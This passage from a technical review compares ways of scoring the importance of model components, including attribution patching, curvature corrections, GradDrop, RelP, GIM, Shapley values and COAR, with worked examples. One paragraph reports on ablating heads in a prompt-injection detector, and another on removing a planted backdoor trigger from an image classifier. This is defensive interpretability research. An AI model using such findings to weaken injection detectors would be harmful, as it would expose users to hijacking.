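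One cause is that the usual matching score ignores sign. A match can point in the opposite direction from the true feature, and SAE activations can't be negative, so the matched feature stays off. Adding its direction to the activations with the right sign still changed the output as intended, so these features can be used to steer the model even though they are useless for monitoring it.

A component can also matter to a behaviour and contain readable information about it without carrying the computation in a form that works in other contexts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He chose heads by ablation, and simple classifiers could then identify the task type from their outputs with 76–93% accuracy.

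Ablating five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring one head's original activations at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it. Quirke also copied that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats. But copying them from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the patch was not specifically transferring addition.

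None of the prompt-side heads and head sets in Quirke's main comparison passed this transfer test. The method did work when he added a known task vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task, which raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector failed when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do something else, so the test may be too weak to detect a computation that is there. Since Quirke selected the heads by ablation, his results also can't show how well decodability would rank heads by their effects.

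### Attention patterns and head contributions

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested an attention-based ranking of heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on single-cell gene activity. Geneformer's tokens are genes, and some researchers treat attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then ablated the top heads and measured how well the model predicted which genes change when an experiment suppresses a given gene.

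Removing the top 50 heads lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

The effect metric may partly explain this result. The baseline of 0.704 equals the AUROC he reports for predictions from the attention in layer 13 alone. If the ablation tests also used that layer's attention, ablating heads in later layers could not have changed the AUROC. This would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 when every head in layer 14 was ablated. It could also explain why random heads had a larger effect, since some of them would be in earlier layers. Ablating the top-ranked heads changed the model's own output logits 23 times as much as ablating random heads did, so the ranking may still be informative about effects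 on the model's output.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined two scores for heads in a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. One score measures how far a head's output pushes the classifier towards "injection" or "benign". The other measures how much of the residual stream the head supplies. They chose six heads by each score and by the product of the two, once for correctly detected attacks and once for correctly accepted benign prompts. The table shows how much ablating each set lowered the F1 score:

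| Heads chosen for | Combined score | Push towards a class | Share of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Accepted benign prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Judged by F1, the combined score did best for attacks but not for benign prompts. However, F1 here measures how well the classifier detects attacks, so it is a poor test of heads chosen for their role in accepting benign prompts. Ablating the benign-prompt heads chosen by the combined score made the classifier correctly accept 9 fewer prompts, while ablating those chosen by push alone made it correctly accept 47 more. The combined score did better by this count, but a loss of 9 out of about 20,000 benign prompts is too small to show that the heads matter for accepting them.

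## Testing gradient-based scores

Unlike activation statistics, gradient scores measure sensitivity, but only at the component's original activation, and a patch can move the activation far from that value.

### The estimate and its error

Taylor's theorem splits the effect of a patch into three parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla_a M\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{\Phi(\delta)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

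*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *M* at the original activation. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so its error is the curvature term plus the remainder. Zhang and Wang show that the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the patch. Halving the length of a patch halves the estimate, but it divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. Gradient scores should therefore work better for small components than for whole layers.

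The worst errors occur where *M* is flat at the starting point. Take *M* = sigmoid(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^−*a*), and a patch that moves *a* from 6 to −2, so δ = −8:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.119 − 0.998 | −0.878 |
| First-order estimate | 0.00247 × (−8) | −0.020 |
| Curvature term | ½ × (−0.00245) × 64 | −0.079 |
| Second-order estimate | −0.020 − 0.079 | −0.098 |

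The first-order estimate is more than 40 times too small. Adding the curvature term helps, but the result is still about nine times too small, because the steep part of the curve lies far from the starting point. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that compares the curvature term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

The score here is about 4. Even a score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or sign, so a score of 4 correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy. But it greatly understates the error, which is over 40 times the estimate.

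Some effect metrics have zero gradient at the unpatched model, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. For example, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the KL divergence from the original output is zero before any patch and can't be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at a minimum of this metric, where all gradients are zero. A logit difference avoids this problem.

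### Good rankings from poor estimates

Gradient scores are older than the name "attribution patching". If the replacement value is zero, δ = −*a* and the estimate is the activation times the gradient, with the sign reversed. Kramár and colleagues list several earlier papers that used similar formulas to prune networks. One of these, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) by Michel, Levy and Neubig, is about attention heads.

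Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to the connections between components. They ranked the connections by absolute score, kept the top *k*, and checked how well these matched circuits that other researchers had found by hand. They compared this with ACDC, a slower algorithm that patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching matched the known circuits best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC did best on the third.

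However, the scores were poor estimates of the patching effects. On a task in which a small model completes a Python function's documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the measured effects of patching each connection and found *R*² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which scatter alone would give. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and 0.531/0.52 is close to 1, so the scores and the effects varied by about the same amount. Syed and colleagues, though, took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. Attribution patching did overestimate a few outliers, where the logit difference levelled off partway through the patch.

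Gradient scores can fit the patching effects poorly and still find a good circuit, because the circuit depends only on which connections rank in the top *k*. Overestimating a connection that already belongs there can greatly reduce *R*² without changing the selection. The hand-made circuits are also a different target from the patching effects, and ACDC can make mistakes even though each of its measurements is exact. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the connections that the gradient method had kept. Their results support using gradient scores to filter connections, but not to measure the effect of any one connection.

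### Saturation and cancellation

A filter fails when an important component scores near zero. Kramár and colleagues looked for such cases in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two causes.

The first is saturation, as in the sigmoid example. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its attention score. When the weight is close to 1, the gradient with respect to the query or key is almost zero, even if the patch would move the head's attention elsewhere.

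Their fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after:

$$\hat\Delta = (w_{\text{patched}} - w)\cdot\nabla_w M$$

where *w* is the vector of attention weights. If *M* depended linearly on the weight in the sigmoid example, this would give exactly −0.878. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises *M* by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total effect is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% too small.

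GradDrop, their fix for this, runs the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by *L* − 1. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.1/11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

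Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so the effects along its paths through later layers may have cancelled each other instead. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs. For a single pair, they recommend using both GradDrop and the softmax fix. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

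AtP*, which is attribution patching with both fixes, can still miss components. To limit how large a miss could be, the researchers use the random-subset runs described earlier to test an unusual null hypothesis, that a component's effect is at least θ. The smallest θ that the data can reject is the limit. For example, suppose subsets with and without a component differ by 0.02 on average, with a standard error of 0.01. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 0.02 + 3.1 × 0.01 = 0.051. The limit for the leftover components as a group is the largest of their individual limits.

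These tests measured how quickly each method finds the most important components. Kramár and colleagues did not test how close the estimates were to the size of the true causal effects, so good results for AtP* do not justify reporting its scores as effect sizes.

### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the whole patch:

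$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

This is exact except for the error from using a limited number of points. In the sigmoid example, the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1 are 0.0066, 0.0452, 0.1966 and 0.1966. Multiplying each by the step of −2 and summing gives −0.890, close to the true value of −0.878.

To estimate the effect of patching one head, a researcher should move only that head's activation along the path. Zhang and Wang estimate that with ten points, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Patching each head directly gives the exact effects in 1,024 forward passes, so moving one head at a time along the path is useful only for studying the error.

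The common version moves all the components together and needs only one forward and one backward pass per point. Its scores include interactions between components, because each gradient is computed with the other components also partly changed. The scores can help find a circuit, but they don't estimate the effect of changing one component alone, no matter how many points are used.

### Changing the backward pass

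Other methods keep a single backward pass but change the rules for propagating values through it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. RelP treats attention weights, the layer normalisation scale and part of each activation function as constants.

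At a single neuron, either RelP or the gradient can be more accurate, depending on the patch. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. RelP holds this factor fixed and uses it as the slope. At *x* = 1, the factor is 0.84 and the true slope is 1.08. If a patch moves *x* from 1 to 0, the output falls by 0.84, which RelP predicts exactly and the gradient overstates by 29%. If the patch moves *x* from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.11, which is much closer to the gradient's 1.08 than to RelP's 0.84.

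RelP's results for whole layers are much better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with activation patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other seven models they tested, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Patching a whole layer's output is a large step, and Nanda had suggested holding the normalisation scale fixed for such steps. That rule may explain part of RelP's gain.

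Holding the attention weights fixed gives no credit to a component that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to an earlier method with the same rule in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The name task depends on heads of this kind, which direct the attention of the name movers.

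Their own method, GIM, starts from a form of self-repair inside attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Lowering one of the first two attention scores only shifts weight to the other token with the same value, so the output remains 1. Lowering both scores shifts weight to the third token and reduces the output. With *s* for the weights and *g* for the slope of the output with respect to each weight, the slope for attention score *j* is

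$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{score}_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

For the first token, the slope is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0. GIM flattens the weights only during the backward pass. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the slope before any rescaling would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, and the token would get some credit.

GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input *X* = 3 that produces both a query of 4*X* = 12 and a key of 5*X* = 15. Setting *X* to zero lowers their product from 180 to 0. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it adds the effect of removing the query to the effect of removing the key, each calculated with the other at full size. Dividing by two gives the correct fall of 180.

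GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several components change together. In the three-token example, it gives 0.08, which is wrong for a change to one score, where the ordinary gradient of zero is correct. This mismatch may explain GIM's mixed results in Zhang and Wang's tests against single-head patching. GIM lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, but on the five most important heads it did significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. A researcher who wants to find circuits may still prefer GIM, but should test it against joint interventions.

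### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang estimate the error from the Taylor expansion and add it back:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

HVP stands for Hessian-vector product, here *H*δ. A program can compute it by differentiating the gradient, without building the whole Hessian.

For long patches, they split the path into *K* equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each, which divides the limit on the remainder by *K*². In the sigmoid example, the true effect is −0.878. The estimate is −0.098 with one step and −0.920 with five.

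The table shows part of the comparison with activation patching on attention heads. The error is the average gap between the estimated and true effects for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients changed one head's activation at a time and used ten interpolation points, which was too slow for the larger models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
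|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were long enough for the curvature term to overshoot. The term can also overshoot with a sigmoid. If *a* moves from 1 to −4, the true effect is −0.713 and the first-order estimate is −0.983. The one-step correction changes the estimate to −2.119, while five steps give −0.733.

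The results on facts are harder to explain. With enough points, integrated gradients must converge to the patching effect, yet an error of about 40% remains in Gemma-2-2B. The five-step correction leaves almost the same error, which suggests that both methods have converged and that something other than curvature causes the remaining error. In Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of ten did not lower the error either. The estimates and the reference may have measured slightly different interventions.

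Errors in attribution patching can keep an important head off a shortlist. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, which attends mainly to the previous token, ranks 7th of 144 heads by activation patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the 0.3 threshold Zhang and Wang use to flag suspect estimates. Across all heads, the correction raised top-20 overlap with activation patching from 95% to 100%.

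### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the later layers rather than from the nonlinearity at the component itself. To test this on neurons, they tried correcting the estimate with ½*f''*(*z*)δ², where *z* is the neuron's input and *f* its activation function, and got errors above 750%. But the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2M}{df^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dM}{df}\,f''(z)$$

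so a proper local correction has to multiply *f''* by the slope of *M* with respect to the neuron's output. Without that factor the correction isn't even in the units of *M*, and its failure says little about where the error comes from.

Their other results suggest that much of the error comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when they applied it to neurons before the activation function, and 4.3% when they applied it afterwards. Kramár and colleagues note that the true effect of a patch is the same at either point. Applying the method after the activation function therefore removes most of the error without extra compute.

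SAE features may need no correction. For about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, uncorrected attribution patching scores correlated with the patching effects at 0.9996 or higher. Each feature makes up only a small part of the activation, so patching one changes the activation only slightly.

### Screen, flag and fix

To save compute, Zhang and Wang suggest a three-stage workflow:

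1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag those with a high reliability score.
3. Fix only the flagged estimates, using the curvature correction.

The flags were tested on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The score distinguished bad estimates (relative error above 50%) from good ones with an AUROC of 0.70. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

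Zhang and Wang also divided the components into quarters by patch length, and separately by the size of the true effect. The AUROC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters of both divisions, in every model they evaluated. The poor overall result may therefore come largely from tiny effects, for which even a small absolute error is a large relative one. However, users don't know the true effects before patching, so they can divide components only by patch length. The result for all components is the safer guide to how the flags will perform in a new setting.

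In GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads with a reliability score above 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement for a reported 28% of the compute. This saving is hard to achieve in practice because the score's numerator is the curvature correction, so once a researcher has computed the score, the one-step correction needs only an addition.

Computing the correction for many heads at once can also make the estimates for single patches less accurate. Zhang and Wang describe using one Hessian-vector product for all the patches together and then reading off each head's part, which includes its interactions with all the other heads. Suppose *M* = *a*₁*a*₂, and both activations go from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone lowers *M* by 1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The joint correction changes both estimates from −1 to −0.5. These are fair shares of the joint effect, equal to the Shapley values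 apart from the sign, but they're wrong as predictions for single patches.

A correction without interactions needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, which takes more compute than the single forward pass that would measure the effect exactly. Zhang and colleagues timed both on an MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B, using factual prompts. Correcting 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds with one step and about 132 seconds with four, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 seconds. Patching the component is therefore usually the best way to fix a flagged estimate.

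### Learning corrections from a few patches

Zhang and colleagues also used exact measurements to improve the estimates for unpatched components. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on patterns that often appear in the errors.

On a single prompt, the attribution scores of many neurons tend to err in the same direction. Guided-AP patches 64 neurons, chosen to cover the full range of scores, and adds their median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It then patches 192 more neurons, those with the largest scores. On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when the same time was used to patch only the top-scored neurons.

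How well the correction works depends on which neurons are sampled. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-scored neurons instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. The largest estimates have atypical errors, so correcting the other estimates by the same amount makes them less accurate.

These gains matter little for shortlisting neurons, since both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important ones. Plain attribution patching was already accurate here, with a total error of 1.4–1.8% of the total effect. Guided-AP is more useful when a researcher needs accurate values for thousands of small effects.

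Guided-AP estimates each head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the head's average score on new ones. This correction lowered the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias because they measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were large. Suppose a head's estimate is 0.4 too high on half the prompts and 0.2 too low on the rest, so its average is 0.1 too high. If all the measurements come from the first half, the method subtracts 0.4 and leaves the average 0.3 too low. Choosing the calibration prompts at random would avoid this bias.

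Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as learning it used. For studies with fewer prompts, patching more components is a better use of that compute.

### The same score in two robot models

A gradient-based score's accuracy in one model is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions in several ways, such as replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

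Attribution patching had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with activation patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors in π0.5 came from getting the direction of the effect wrong. In several layers, attribution patching predicted almost no effect or a slightly positive one, while activation patching found a clearly negative effect. Excluding these direction errors raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they can't fully explain why it was low.

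The effect metric may be part of the problem. Wulff and Cangelosi used the squared error between the predicted and recorded movements, which is flat where the prediction is perfect, much like KL divergence. If a prediction is off by 0.01 and a patch adds another 0.2, the squared error rises by 0.044, but the gradient-based estimate is only 2 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.004. They found that attribution patching underestimated the effects in most layers of π0.5, which is consistent with this explanation. Patching whole layers also makes the steps large, which may contribute. Wulff and Cangelosi did not test either explanation, and the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause.

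### When to trust, correct or replace a gradient score

A gradient score is good enough for making a shortlist if patching a sample of components, including some with low scores, shows that the score misses few important components. If the sample reveals errors with a known cause, a correction is worth using once it has reduced the error on components or prompts not used to fit it. Patching should replace the score whenever the size or sign of an effect is used as evidence, or when there are few enough components to patch them all.

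| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Shortlisting head outputs, neurons after the activation function, or SAE features | Trust the ranking if the sample supports it, then patch the shortlist |
| Scoring queries or keys | Calculate the new attention weights exactly, then use the gradient |
| Looking for cancellation on a single prompt pair | Use GradDrop |
| Averaging over thousands of prompts from one task | Learn corrections from randomly chosen prompts, and test them on new ones |
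| Scoring whole layers | Patch them, or use RelP if there are too many positions |
| Measuring KL divergence or squared error near its minimum | Change the metric or patch |
| Flagging an estimate as unreliable | Patch that component |
| Claiming that a particular component has a certain effect, or none | Patch it, with the checks for self-repair |

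## Testing Shapley-style scores and other scores fitted to many ablations

Shapley values and related scores summarise thousands of real ablations, each removing a different set of components, whereas gradient scores predict the effect of an intervention without running it. Shapley-style scores can still differ from the results of single ablations, as they did for the redundant heads in the first section.

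### What the Shapley value guarantees

For a network with *n* components, the Shapley value of component *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\,\subseteq\,N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

*N* is the set of all components, and *V*(*S*) is again the performance when only the components in *S* are intact. The formula averages what *i* adds to sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. This equals the average over random orders given in the first section.

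These values always add up to the performance of the full network minus its performance with every component ablated. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing that total that follows three rules, or axioms:

- A component that never changes *V*, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- Two components that always add the same amount get the same value.
- If *V* is the sum of two metrics, a component's value is the sum of its values for each.

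None of the rules mentions the effect of removing one component from the intact network. Suppose the network succeeds (*V* = 1) or fails (*V* = 0) depending on two heads:

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating one head | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from adding one head when the other is absent | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two heads, the Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it. It differs from the single ablation by 0.5 in both cases. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who sees only a Shapley value of 0.5 can't tell whether removing the head would do nothing or destroy the behaviour.

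Ethayarajh and Jurafsky base their proof that single-ablation effects are not Shapley values on a similar split. Component *i* comes last in 1/*n* of all orders, and its contribution there is its single-ablation effect $e_i$. If $m_i$ is its average contribution in the other orders, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}e_i + \frac{n-1}{n}m_i$$

Contrary to their conclusion, $\phi_i$ and $e_i$ can be equal when the second term is non-zero. For example, a component that adds 1 to every set has $e_i = m_i = \phi_i = 1$. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide how far to compress each layer of a language model, also excludes components that don't interact from its claim that the two scores differ. When components do interact, the gap can be large, because the effect of ablating one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone has less than 1% of the weight in that head's Shapley value.

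It helps to ask how much of the rest of the network is missing. Let $D_i(\alpha)$ be the average loss from removing *i* when each other component is already missing with probability α. The single-ablation effect is $D_i(0)$, and the Shapley value is the average over all levels of damage:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 D_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

If either head is enough, $D_i(\alpha) = \alpha$, because removing one matters only when the other is missing. If both are needed, $D_i(\alpha) = 1-\alpha$. Both expressions average to 0.5.

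### Sampling orders

An exact calculation is possible with very few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's effect between its query, key and value inputs, which takes eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations. For the 32 layers of a language model, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 32 × 2^32 evaluations, or about 137 billion. Storing the result for each set of layers would cut this to 4.3 billion, still far too many.

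Researchers therefore draw random orders, remove the components one at a time in each order, and record the change in *V* at every step. Each order gives one sample for every component. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If a component's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.005, which is enough to find the largest values but not to rank thousands of tiny ones.

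Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts for image classifiers. They remove filters in a given order, and once the network barely works, they count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. They also sample adaptively, stopping for a filter when its confidence interval lies clearly above or below the 100th largest value. In SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, adaptive sampling took fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with around 100,000 for plain sampling. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Skipping the badly damaged networks saved roughly another factor of ten.

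They then scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, using accuracy as *V* and replacing removed filters with their mean outputs. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters changed nothing. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance, a score based on integrated gradients, they had to remove about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters left 8% accuracy with Shapley values and 40% with conductance. In the four classes they present, removing the filters ranked highest by single ablation also did less damage than removing those with the highest Shapley values.

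These tests show that the highest-scoring filters matter jointly, which is close to what a Shapley value measures, but not that any one filter's value predicts the effect of removing it alone. The values also depend heavily on the metric. When Ghorbani and Zou replaced accuracy with a measure of how well an attacker could fool the network, the new values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the old ones.

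Negative values identify components that hurt performance. In a classifier that predicts gender from photographs, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Average accuracy on the same test set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, compared with 88.7% after removing 105 filters chosen by conductance.

### Pruning heads with negative values

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, William Held and Diyi Yang look for harmful attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They trained the model on English examples of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and labelling parts of speech. They then estimated the heads' Shapley values separately for each language, using zero ablation and taking accuracy on 512 examples as *V*.

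They stop sampling a head once its lower confidence bound is positive, and prune it if its upper bound is negative. The bound is conservative, so showing that a head lowers accuracy by one percentage point takes more than 1,000 sampled contributions, however little they vary. Three separate runs chose the same heads to prune.

On the sentence task, pruning four to nine heads per language significantly improved accuracy in 12 of 15 languages. Chinese, for example, rose from 73.5% to 77.2%. The largest gain was on Chinese parts of speech:

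| Heads removed (18 of 144) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Chosen by a gradient score | 48.9% |
| Chosen at random | 55.3% |
| Negative Shapley value | 62.6% |

Random pruning accounts for about 5 of the 12 points gained, so part of the improvement came from removing heads, regardless of which ones. The gradient score from Michel and colleagues is a weak baseline here because it ignores sign and can't separate harmful heads from useful ones. A set of 144 single ablations would also have given signs, but Held and Yang did not include it among their pruning baselines.

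Their sampling also departs from the Shapley definition. They stop each order when fewer than half the heads remain, to favour the effects that heads have in a mostly intact model. If the skipped steps are left out of the average, α runs only from 0 to 0.5. A head with one equal substitute then scores about 0.25, and a head that needs one partner scores about 0.75. The scores are no longer guaranteed to satisfy the Shapley axioms, but they are a better guide to the effect of removing one head.

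### Fitting a regression to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, choose the level of damage directly. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one input at a time:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components, set their weights to zero and record the output.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
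3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were intact.

If *C'* is the ablated set, the fitted model is

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i\,\notin\,C'} w_i$$

and $w_i$ is the score of component *i*. The output *f* is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class.

With thousands of components, $w_i$ is close to $D_i(\alpha)$ at the chosen α. With α = 5%, a head with one equal substitute would score about 0.05 and a head that needs one partner about 0.95, so COAR stays much closer to single ablation than the Shapley value does. The Shapley value weights every set size equally, so half its weight falls on networks with more than half their components missing, and COAR never tests those networks.

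Shah and colleagues used three image classifiers. Each run is a forward pass of an ablated network on one image:

| Model | Components | Ablated per run | Runs | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

COAR needs 2.4 to 22 times as many runs as a full sweep of single ablations, which takes one run per component. Shah and colleagues found that using two to five times fewer runs reduced COAR's accuracy only slightly.

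To test the scores, they ablated new random sets of components and correlated the predicted outputs with the measured ones. When they removed 5% of ResNet-50's components, the correlation averaged 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best alternative, which summed single-ablation effects. Conductance and a related score called internal influence had low correlations in all three models. COAR still had the highest correlation when they removed a different share of components than they had used for fitting. In ResNet-18, its correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% of components removed to 0.68 with 15% removed.

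The comparison favours COAR because the test uses the same kind of intervention as the fitting. If the test had been to predict the effect of removing one filter, single ablation would have been exact by definition. The result does show that single effects are a poor basis for predicting the effect of removing 1,136 filters at once. COAR is also far from exact at this, since its correlation of 0.65 means it explains about 42% of the variance.

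COAR's scores also can't establish the size or sign of a single component's effect, although Shah and colleagues read each score as the estimated effect of ablating that component. Every ablated set has the same size, so adding 0.1 to all the scores and lowering *b* to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine the order of the signed scores but not their absolute level. A claim about the size or sign of one component's effect requires ablating that component directly.

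The ordering is useful for deciding which components to remove. Shah and colleagues chose them by comparing scores on target images with scores on other images. Zeroing eight filters of ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. They also tested a classifier trained with a backdoor, in which a blue square planted in an image made the classifier predict "airplane". Removing 25 components raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. They also report that COAR makes useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

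### Separating redundancy from synergy

A researcher who has measured many sets of components can report more than their average. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 small heads on the name task, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU. They used mean ablation and left the model's other heads intact. For each head they recorded three gains in the logit difference: the smallest in any combination (*U*), the gain when the other nine were ablated (π), and the largest (*L*). They then defined

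$$\text{redundancy} = \pi - U, \qquad \text{synergy} = L - \pi$$

When either of two heads is enough, each has redundancy 1 and synergy 0, and when both are needed, each has redundancy 0 and synergy 1. Redundancy and synergy therefore distinguish the two cases, while each head's Shapley value is the same in both.

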